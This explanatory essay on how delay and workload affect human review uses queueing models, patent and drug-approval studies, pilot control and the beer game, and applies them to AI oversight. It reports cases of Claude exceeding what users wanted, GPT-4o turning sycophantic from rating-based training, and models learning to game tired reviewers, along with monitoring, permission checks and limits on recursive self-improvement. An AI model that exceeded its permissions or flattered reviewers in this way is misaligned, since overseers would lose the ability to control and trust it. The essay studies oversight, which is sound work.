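In a busy team, nearly all review latency is waiting time. American patents are an extreme example. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) reports that an examiner spends only 19 hours on an average application, although the applicant may wait several years for a final decision.

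Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. In the simplest queue, an average of λ cases arrive each day at random times. The team takes them one at a time, in order, and can finish an average of μ a day. Let W be the average time from a case's arrival to its completion. A new case finds λW others ahead of it on average, because that is how many arrive in the time one case spends there. Each of them takes the team 1/μ days on average, and so does the new case. Therefore

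W = (λW + 1)/μ, which gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose a team can review 10 cases a day (all the numbers for this team are invented). If 8 arrive each day, the average case takes half a day. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days. Reviewing a case takes a tenth of a day either way, so at the higher arrival rate, 95 per cent of the two days is waiting.

There are several ways to get those two days down.

| Change | Capacity per day | Arrivals per day | Average latency |
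|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 | 2 days |
| A quarter more reviewing capacity | 12.5 | 9.5 | 0.33 days |
| Fewer faults, so fewer cases | 10 | 7 | 0.33 days |
| Software settles 2.5 cases a day | 10 | 7 | 0.33 days |
| 20 per cent less time per case | 12.5 | 9.5 | 0.33 days |

The last four rows all have a latency of a third of a day, so a company that tracks only latency can't tell them apart. Cutting the time per case is the tempting choice because it needs no new staff, no better software and no fall in the number of faults. The trade also looks good, since the reviewer spends only a fiftieth of a day less on each case and the average case finishes 1.67 days sooner.

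Some of the waiting comes from variation in review times. If every case took exactly a tenth of a day to review, average latency at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from 2 days to about 1.05, without cutting the average time spent on each case. Sharing a queue also reduces latency. If two reviewers could each handle 5 cases a day, average latency would be four days with separate queues and about two with a shared one.

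### When the cases come back

Suppose the team cuts its time per case by 20 per cent, and a share r of its hurried reviews come back because a user appeals or the fault reappears. Each case then needs 1/(1 − r) reviews on average, so the team has to do 9.5/(1 − r) reviews a day. The average time until a case is finished for good becomes 1/((1 − r)·12.5 − 9.5) days.

| Share of reviews that come back | Reviews needed per day | Average latency of one review | Average time until the case is finished |
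|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0.33 days | 0.33 days |
| 10% | 10.6 | 0.51 days | 0.57 days |
| 20% | 11.9 | 1.6 days | 2 days |
| 22% | 12.2 | 3.1 days | 4 days |
| More than 24% | More than 12.5 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If 20 per cent of reviews come back, the average case takes as long in total as before. If no cases came back before the change, shorter reviews save time overall only when the percentage of reviews that come back is smaller than the percentage cut in review time. A team at this break-even point might still report an improvement, because each review now takes 1.6 days instead of 2.

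If more than 24 per cent of closed cases come back, the team can't keep up, though this may be hard to see at first. At 30 per cent, the queue grows by only 0.75 cases a day, or 15 cases in 20 working days, which could be mistaken for the effect of a busy month. If wrongly closed cases take a month to reappear, the team's figures will look excellent until then.

This edge is a capacity limit, not a delay margin. Past it, the queue grows steadily instead of oscillating, and lowering the gain wouldn't help unless it also reduced the number of reviews. But a growing queue lengthens τ, so a correction loop that has to wait for these reviews will eventually exceed its critical delay too.

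Psychologists' drift-diffusion model gives a rough idea of how likely a return rate of 24 per cent is when reviewers work faster. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it is strong enough for one of two answers, and a person in a hurry accepts weaker evidence. The average decision time is proportional to (1 − 2e)·ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the error rate. If a reviewer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time spent 20 per cent less time on each decision, the error rate would rise to about 7.6 per cent. That is about half as many errors again, but still far below 24 per cent. The model suits quick judgements better than long investigations, and accuracy could fall much faster if reviewers save time by skipping a whole step, such as running the code. Still, modest haste seems more likely to increase mistakes than to cause a runaway queue.

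Many of those mistakes never come back to the queue. If a reviewer dismisses a real fault as a false alarm and nobody notices, the queue gets shorter and the loop loses gain. In the earlier invented example, if hurried reviewers confirmed 60 per cent of the faults they saw instead of 90, the loop would correct 29 per cent of the error instead of 43. The lower gain increases the delay margin, so the loop is technically more stable, but users are worse off because the standing error d/k rises by half. If a fault grows by itself, the weaker correction may no longer stop the growth.

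### Patent examiners with half the time

Patent examiners provide the best evidence on shorter reviews, because their time allowance shrinks on a known schedule. With each promotion, the US Patent Office expects an examiner to spend roughly 10 to 15 per cent fewer hours on an application. For applications in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at GS-7, a junior grade, to 23.4 hours at GS-14.

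Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office had finished processing by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so newly promoted examiners shouldn't be getting easier ones.

As the time allowed for each application fell by about half, the share of applications that patent examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness, a kind of rejection that is especially slow because the examiner has to piece together several sources. The additional patents seemed weaker, since owners tended to renew them less often and later patents tended to cite them less.

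Experience doesn't explain the increase in grant rates. Rates jumped when examiners reached GS-14, then fell about 7 percentage points by the examiners' ninth year at that grade. Some promotions let examiners sign off more of their own work, which might make them more lenient, but grant rates also rose after promotions that didn't change supervision. To conclude that the extra patents were mistakes, we have to assume that examiners with enough time usually get the decision right. That seems reasonable, and the renewal figures support it.

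The errors went in one direction because an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application is legally required to grant it, and finding a reason takes time. In AI review, the kind of error that haste causes would also depend on the default. OpenAI's rule is that staff pause an agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so hurried reviewers would tend to cause unnecessary pauses. Haste would tend to let faults through if reviewers instead had to establish a fault before anyone acted.

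### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The evidence on drug approvals is better known and more disputed. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target times for reviewing new drugs: six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for most others. The FDA had to meet these targets for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the finding.

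Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data over a longer period. They first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Under a six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. After the deadline, the rate fell by a factor of nearly twelve by month eight. There was no such peak before the law.

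They then compared 337 drugs by whether the FDA had approved them in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Safety alerts were also more common, but the increase in discontinued dosage forms wasn't statistically significant.

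Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After correcting both, they found the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. With only 337 drugs and few withdrawals, a handful of corrections could make a large difference, so the precise ratios shouldn't carry much weight.

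The result is also hard to read as evidence about short reviews, because a drug approved in month six had a longer review than one approved in month four. The study tests whether officials rush the end of a review, when they settle things like warnings and dosage, rather than whether they spend too little time overall. Difficult drugs may also be more likely to take up all the available time, and they could have more safety problems however carefully the FDA reviewed them.

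*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this problem by looking at dates with no official role in drug review. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.64 per cent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays: before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Officials were probably trying to finish pending work before these dates.

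Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a lenient December review. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the December drugs had even more reported adverse effects. We would expect this pattern if a backlog leads to hastier decisions. But these reports are an imperfect measure of safety, because doctors and patients report only some problems and widely used drugs attract more reports.

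Even so, faster approval could do more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they can't count the patients those drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, some haste might be an improvement, though that would be a reason to speed up reviews all year rather than only in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest either limiting how many drugs an agency approves in one month or reviewing the December approvals again in January.

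The FDA has since begun a much larger experiment. According to a letter by Congressman Jake Auchincloss, a voucher programme that made its first awards in October 2025 promises reviews in one to two months. Safety problems can take years to emerge, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Reading code that AI wrote

Code review is closer to the work of an AI company. In a 2009 study of programmers' exercises, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective pace, at which reviewers caught more than half of the defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of ordinary reviews at Mozilla, in which 54 per cent missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved.

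AI has greatly increased the amount of code to read. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, enough for 1,200 to 2,000 lines at 200 lines an hour. Developers described more and larger changes, authors who took less responsibility for their code, and pressure to be productive. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

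Some of the lost attention may not have been needed. In the survey, 71 per cent of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. If software reliably finds the small mistakes, a person can spend less time on a change and still catch what matters most. However, the survey results are developers' own impressions, and only about 9 per cent of those invited took part.

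He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting, but the share of changes that engineers later reverted stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging.

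This is the best evidence that shallower human review needn't lead to more failures. By then, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and it may have caught what people no longer looked for. Human comments may also have mattered less than people assumed. But reverts and fixes reflect only faults that someone has found. Code that is hard to maintain, or that contains an unexploited security flaw, wouldn't show up in either figure. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may not do as well.

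Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used a code-quality tool to check 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. The fixes had introduced new problems, mostly poor structure that makes code harder to maintain, but also a smaller number of bugs, which were often severe. A merge therefore isn't good evidence that a change was sound. The study's headline result doesn't include a comparison with a matching set of human-written fixes, so it doesn't show that hurried reviews were to blame.

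Automated review doesn't always shorten the queue either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Overloaded developers may be the most likely to try it, which would hide some of the benefit. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, merged pull requests about 4 per cent faster when GitHub's Copilot tool had reviewed them. But they merged bot-written ones with a Copilot review about 21 per cent more slowly.

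Developers in the survey preferred changes that reduce reviewers' work before it reaches them. For example, Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before submitting anything. In the queueing model, this lowers both the number of reviews and the share that come back, without reducing the time spent on each case.

### From six months of testing to a few days

Developers face a similar choice about testing models before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had only days. The claims came from eight people, either OpenAI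 staff or outside testers. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The Financial Times' sources complained about which models OpenAI tested, as well as the schedule. OpenAI had promised to test whether people could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version it released.

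OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be right, because the number of days doesn't measure the amount of testing. Software can run more tests in a weekend than a small team could in months. It helps less with problems that people find only by using a model for a long time and following up on surprises. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4 discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. Testers with only one week would need a different way to find those.

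Shorter testing also has a different benefit from faster incident review. It brings the launch forward, but it speeds up the correction of faults that users already face only if the new model contains the fix.

There seem to be no comparable public figures for OpenAI's 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell whether testing periods have shrunk further or lengthened again. The number of days would also be less informative now, because OpenAI monitors its most capable models during training runs that involve tools, and so some checking happens before any formal testing period.

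### Letting software sort the cases

Automated sorting can shorten the queue and give reviewers more time for serious cases. If software settles 40 per cent of the original team's cases by itself, 5.7 a day are left for the reviewers. Even if they spend 25 per cent longer on each one, which lowers their capacity to 8 a day, the average latency falls from 2 days to 0.43.

This is an improvement only if the software wrongly settles few serious cases. Suppose reviewers used to miss 20 per cent of serious cases and, with more time, now miss 15 per cent of those that reach them. If the software wrongly settles a share m of the serious cases, the company misses m + 0.15·(1 − m) of them overall. This is below the old 20 per cent only if m is less than about 6 per cent. The company misses about 17 per cent of serious cases if m is 2 per cent, and 23.5 per cent if m is 10 per cent.

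It is hard to measure m with spot checks. If one case in twenty is serious, software with an m of 6 per cent would wrongly settle about ten serious cases a year, out of nearly 1,400 it settled. Staff who rechecked one in twenty of the settled cases would find a serious one about once every two years.

A company can learn more by testing the software on cases it already knows are serious. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had misbehaved. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI already knew about these incidents, the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

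The software can also rank the cases without settling any. If the original team always put serious cases first, even interrupting other work, those cases would take about a tenth of a day on average, and the rest would take 2.1 days instead of 2. A serious case that the software ranked too low would wait about two days for a reviewer, but one that it wrongly settled might never reach a reviewer.

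## How do human reviewers adapt to a different delay?

People tend to correct more strongly when they see the results sooner, which can cancel the stability gained from a shorter delay. The equations so far leave this out because they treat the person as a fixed rule with one gain and one delay. Aviation engineers have measured how pilots change their behaviour to suit the machine, and have included that change in their equations.

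### Pilots who adjust to the machine

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) reviews these measurements for a NATO advisory group. In a typical experiment, a pilot watches a screen that shows the error between a moving target and the machine's response, and uses a small stick to keep the error near zero. The target moves unpredictably, so the pilot can't learn its path. The experimenters then change what the stick controls.

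| What the stick controls | What the person did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Added up the error over time and corrected the total | 0.18 s |
| Speed | Corrected in proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
| Speed, in a machine whose error grows by itself | Corrected in proportion to the error | 0.07 s |
| Acceleration | Corrected in proportion to how fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

(A relatively untrained person produced the first row, and a professional instructor pilot the other three.)

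The pilot behaved differently with different machines, but pilot and machine together behaved in nearly the same way around the crossover frequency. McRuer's crossover model describes the pair as

L(s) = ω·e^(−τs)/s,

where ω is the crossover frequency and τ is the effective delay. A machine that turns stick movements into speed supplies the 1/s itself, so the pilot only has to add gain. A machine that turns them into acceleration supplies 1/s², and the pilot has to cancel one of those factors by responding to the trend, which takes longer. Jagacinski and Flach conclude that we are more likely to find a constant pattern in the person and machine together than in the person alone.

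This is the bather's loop again, with ω as the gain, so the earlier formula applies:

delay margin = π/(2ω) − τ.

McRuer and Krendel also fit the model to measurements in which the target moved at the same pace for each machine.

| | Stick controls speed | Stick controls acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's delay, τ | 0.18 s | 0.33 s |
| Crossover frequency, ω | 4.75 rad/s | 3.25 rad/s |
| Critical delay, π/(2ω) | 0.33 s | 0.48 s |
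| Delay margin | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |

The pilots' delay was 0.15 seconds shorter with the easier machine. They also corrected more strongly, which lowered the critical delay by 0.15 seconds, so the margin stayed the same. In the earlier example of a team that halved its delay, raising the gain from 0.1 to about 0.147 would also have left the margin unchanged.

McRuer and Krendel's account of how pilots set their gain predicts this. When the target barely moves, a pilot uses about the highest gain that the basic delay allows, so the margin is close to zero. McRuer and Krendel point out that small movements then keep circulating between pilot and machine even without any outside disturbance. When the target moves faster, the pilot's muscles tense, which shortens the delay, while the gain stays about the same. The margin is then the time saved by tensing, which depends mainly on how fast the target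 moves.

Pilots have a good reason to work so close to the stability limit. When the target moves slowly, their typical error is roughly inversely proportional to the gain ω, so doubling the gain roughly halves the error.

The equal margins in these experiments show that a person's gain and delay can change together, which the fixed-gain calculation rules out. They don't prove that people always respond to a shorter delay this way, because the two machines differed in more than the delay, and the pilots were well trained, highly motivated and paying full attention.

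Experimenters have also used unstable machines to measure a pilot's delay. They gradually increase the rate at which the error grows until the pilot loses control. A pilot with a longer delay loses control at a lower growth rate, as we would expect from the limit on a·τ for faults that grow by themselves. Laboratories have used this test to study the effects of fatigue, alcohol and noise.

### When pilots overcorrect

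In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. This happened to *Enterprise*, the Space Shuttle's test vehicle, near touchdown on its fifth and final free flight on 26 October 1977. Gizmodo quotes NASA describing it as "a potentially dangerous control problem during a landing". The first four free flights had no such oscillation.

*Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation* reports that the pilot was moving the hand controller 20 degrees from one extreme to the other about once every two seconds. These movements exceeded a limit on how fast the control system could respond in pitch. Beyond such a limit, the control surfaces fall behind the pilot's commands, and larger corrections put them further behind. The delay therefore depends on the size of the correction, so a margin calculated from small movements would be too optimistic.

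In the one-variable equation, a cycle at the edge of stability lasts four times the delay, so a two-second cycle would mean a total delay of about half a second. This is only a rough figure because an aircraft is more complicated than the equation. *Comparison of analytical predictions of longitudinal short period pilot-induced oscillations* analyzes more rigorously how much combined delay from the pilot and control system the Shuttle could tolerate. In simulator tests, oscillations appeared when the added delay was about as long as in the *Enterprise* flights, and disappeared when engineers shortened it.

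Measurements of pilots suggest how such a failure can begin. Suppose a pilot is used to a delay of 0.18 seconds and has a crossover frequency of 4.75 rad/s. If the delay suddenly rises to 0.33 seconds and the pilot doesn't adjust, ω·τ becomes 1.57, which leaves practically no margin. The pilot would have been safe if the delay had fallen instead.

A review team that has got used to fast reviews is vulnerable if reviews suddenly slow down, just as the retuned loop was when its reviewers were away.

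Pilots may also change how they respond once an oscillation starts. The National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes pilots who at first correct the error they see and may then begin to move in time with the oscillation. No single gain and delay would describe both behaviours. Delay also isn't the only cause of these oscillations. McRuer (1995) uses famous cases to show that many different interactions between pilot and aircraft can lead to severe ones.

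According to Powers, in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, NASA changed its procedures to make landings easier and added a filter to the stick that made any oscillation less severe, rather than relying on pilots to adapt better.

### Forgetting corrections that are already on the way

Pilots see the effects of their corrections within a second, but people who manage slower systems often forget about corrections that haven't taken effect yet. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied this with the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about delays.

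Four players each run one business in a supply chain, which consists of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Players pay 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar a week for every case they owe a customer. They can't discuss their plans with each other. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

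Although demand changed only once, orders and stocks swung in cycles of about 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Teams' costs were ten times what a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings could achieve. Sterman collected results from 192 players but analysed only the 44 whose teams had kept reliable records. The teams he left out tended to do slightly worse, so the full group probably did no better.

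Sterman described each player's orders with the equation

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·orders on the way).

Here α is the gain, and β is the share of earlier orders that the player takes into account. In the simulations, the best setting for both was 1, which means correcting the whole shortfall every week and counting everything already on order. The players' average β was only 0.34. Sterman compares a player with a β of zero to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come yet.

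Two of the factories show how much this matters. The player running the Grizzly team's factory had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. New beer took three weeks to arrive, so the player could order almost twice the shortfall before any of it came. For this delay, the earlier formula for repeated reviews gives a stability limit of about 0.62, slightly below the player's gain. The factory's orders rose to 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases. The player running the Suds team's factory had an α of 0.35 and counted all the orders on the way. That factory faced larger swings in demand than Grizzly's, but reduced them instead of making them worse.

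Most players didn't realise they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them to draw what customers had ordered, most drew a curve that rose and then fell. Many thought better forecasts would have helped. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested a version of this by telling players the distribution of customer demand in advance, but the players still made the swings grow along the supply chain. Similarly, an AI company whose complaints keep swinging between "too strict" and "too lenient" might blame fickle users when its own late corrections are the cause.

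Shorter delays seem to help people in these experiments. In 1995, Ernst Diehl and Sterman varied the delay and the strength of the feedback in another stock-management task, and players fell further short of the best possible results as either one increased. In 2004, Joel Steckel, Sunil Gupta and Anirvan Banerji found that shorter cycle times improved results in a simulated supply chain, but sharing sales data didn't always help. People may therefore react more strongly when the delay is shorter, which offsets part of the benefit, and still get better results.

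Reviewers can also improve with practice. In two beer game experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, players did significantly better after repeated attempts. Most AI incidents don't offer that kind of practice, because reviewers can't replay the same incident to see what a smaller correction would have done.

### Approving almost everything

People who supervise AI agents can become less careful as their approvals get faster. Claude Code, for example, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The figure had risen to 97 per cent by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

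A high approval rate is possible even when people read every request. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, but they may do so for many reasons other than safety.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

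The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who approve requests without reading them may also get through more requests, which could explain part of the fall. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that real users would have to be far more careful than the testers for these requests to offer much protection.

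The tester could take as long as needed, so this differs somewhat from making mistakes under time pressure. Reading a request takes effort and interrupts the user's work, while someone who approves without reading will be right almost every time and is unlikely to find out about the exceptions straight away. Review latency falls as the user reads less, but so does the gain, which here is the share of dangerous commands that the user stops.

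Faster agents make this worse by sending more requests. As a rough illustration, suppose a user stops 17 per cent of dangerous commands during the first 50 requests of a session and 5 per cent after that. If dangerous commands are spread evenly through the session, the user will stop 17 per cent of them in a session of 50 requests but only 8 per cent in a session of 200.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this problem goes beyond fatigue within one session. It reviews research on automation and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing that work themselves, so they become less able to spot the agent's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing that as machines take over the routine work, people get worse at handling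 the rare cases that still need them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model may then produce more of them, making careful review harder. Their paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure it in a deployed system. The loop resembles what happened with GPT-4o, when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a training signal and the model became more sycophantic.

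They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

The experiments on pilots and beer-game players give the objection some support, since people can adapt well to a difficult system. But a pilot sees every error almost immediately, while someone who approves a harmful command may never connect the harm with the approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, which would help with this problem. They also suggest breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole.

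Anthropic's solution was to reduce the number of requests. In "auto mode", software checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones, and it passes the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The software stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse than manual review for someone who reviews every action carefully. Users who see fewer requests may pay more attention to each one, but they get less of the practice that Mitchell and colleagues think reviewers need.

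Many users were already avoiding the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, which reduces the gain of this kind of review to zero in those sessions.

### How reviewers depart from the fixed rule

A reviewer's delay depends on the case and the reviewer's workload. Reviewers usually handle severe cases first, as when OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. This widens the margin for the most serious faults, but a heavy workload narrows the margin. The team in the earlier queueing example takes half a day per case when 8 cases arrive each day, and two days when 9.5 arrive. If review is the only source of delay and the gain is 0.9 per day (an invented figure), the critical delay is about 1.75 days, so the team's loop is stable at 8 cases a day but unstable at 9.5.

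Reviewers can also anticipate what a system will do. An engineer who knows that a rollback takes a day to reach every server can ignore new complaints from the servers still waiting for it, instead of ordering a second correction. This widens the margin, just as counting the beer already on order does. But if the rollback doesn't work, the day spent waiting lengthens the delay and narrows the margin. Working out where an error is heading can also take time. The instructor pilot took 0.43 seconds to respond when the task required this and 0.14 seconds when it didn't.

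Learning can widen or narrow the delay margin. A beer-game player who learns to count earlier orders widens it. Pilots in training learn to respond sooner, which widens the margin, but also to correct more strongly, which narrows it. A Claude Code user may learn that approving everything saves time. That lowers the gain, so overcorrection becomes less likely, but harmful actions get through more often.

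Incentives have a similar effect on the gain. If a manager counts how many cases each reviewer closes, reviewers have a reason to dismiss doubtful faults. Dismissing them lowers the gain, which widens the margin unless the fault grows by itself. After a public failure, the manager might reward reviewers for intervening, and they could start to correct small faults too strongly, which narrows the margin. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage careful review, and not letting people oversee an AI system if they benefit when its output is approved.

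Unlike a fixed controller, a person with enough authority can stop the process or change the rules. Stopping an agent widens the margin, as in a blocking review. Similarly, letting go of the stick ends a pilot-induced oscillation if the aircraft is stable by itself, although a pilot may not be able to let go just above a runway. The effect of changing the rules depends on how often people change them. NASA's changes to the Shuttle made oscillations less of a problem, but switching between a strict and a lenient policy every week can make a stable system unstable.

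Not every reviewer has the authority to stop the process. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures in advance or as they happen, from oversight, which reviews what happened or sets policy. They warn that someone who only approves predetermined decisions adds a "veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process. Such a person acts more like a fixed rule than we would expect of a human reviewer, and can't widen the margin by stopping the process.

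### Matching corrections to the age of the information

The fixed-delay formula doesn't transfer to human review because a reviewer's gain and delay both change with workload, experience and the size of the fault, often at the same time. If a company put its average gain and average review time into π/(2k) − τ, the result might look precise but would be of little use for predicting what its reviewers would do in a crisis.

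Human reviewers still need to match the strength of their corrections to the age of their information, even if they don't follow a fixed rule. The team that removed half the visible error every day overshot because its data were four days old. More experienced reviewers would have overshot too, unless they had made smaller corrections, kept track of corrections that hadn't yet shown up in the data, or corrected the whole fault once and then waited.

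Reviewers can also correct too weakly for the information they have. The testers saw each dangerous command before it could run and could have stopped it with one click, but after 50 requests only about one in twenty testers rejected it. Their information was already up to date, so showing them the requests sooner wouldn't have helped.

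## When does adding delay make AI development safer?

Adding delay makes AI development safer when it slows the growth of AI capabilities without delaying the repair of faults. A developer can hold back new models while trying to speed up its incident response without contradicting itself, because the two delays are in different feedback loops.

A delay in the correction loop makes people respond to out-of-date information about an error. In the growth loop, AI models help researchers build more capable models, which then help build the next ones. A delay there slows progress because researchers have to work with an older, weaker model.

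### What a wait does to growth

Let x be the capability of a company's newest model, expressed as a single number. Suppose the company's researchers may only use models that are at least T days old, and that they make progress in proportion to the capability of the model they use. Then

x'(t) = g·x(t − T),

where g is the growth rate without a wait. This is the shower equation with a plus sign, because the feedback adds to x instead of reducing it.

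To solve the equation, suppose that capability grows like e^(λt). The newest model is then e^(λT) times as capable as the one in use, so λ = g·e^(−λT). Multiplying both sides by T·e^(λT) gives

λT·e^(λT) = gT.

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form. W(y) is the number w for which w·e^w equals y, so W(2.718) is about 1. Therefore λT = W(gT), and capability grows at the rate W(gT)/T.

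Suppose capability doubles every 60 days without a wait, so g is 0.01155 per day. This figure and the doubling times derived from it are invented.

| Wait | W(gT) | Growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.16% | 60 days |
| 14 days | 0.141 | 1.00% | 69 days |
| 60 days | 0.444 | 0.74% | 94 days |
| 90 days | 0.581 | 0.65% | 107 days |
| 9 months | 1.08 | 0.39% | 176 days |

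With the 90-day wait, for example, the newest model is 1.79 times as capable as the one researchers are using, so each doubling takes 1.79 times as long, or 107 days.

A wait slows the growth, but no finite wait stops it, because W(gT) is positive whenever gT is. The growth loop has no delay margin because it is already unstable without any delay.

Slower growth can still help the correction loop. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". If a risk grew at the same rate as capability, then under the limit on a·τ, developers would have 15 per cent longer to correct it with the 14-day wait and 79 per cent longer with the 90-day wait.

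A wait of a given length slows fast growth more than slow growth. A 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time by 29 per cent if capability would otherwise double every 30 days, and by 74 per cent if it would otherwise double every 10 days. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to help with AI research. The group thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept such a rule, because they would expect it to make little difference.

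The equation probably exaggerates the effect of a wait, because it assumes that all progress depends on the model in use. Progress also comes from researchers' own ideas and from buying more chips, and a wait affects neither. The equation also assumes that a slightly better model is always becoming available. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a two-week wait would take away only two of each model's 26 weeks of use.

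### Anthropic's 14 days and OpenAI's pause

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic describes this waiting period as an experiment.

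Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could then extend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents speed limits as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

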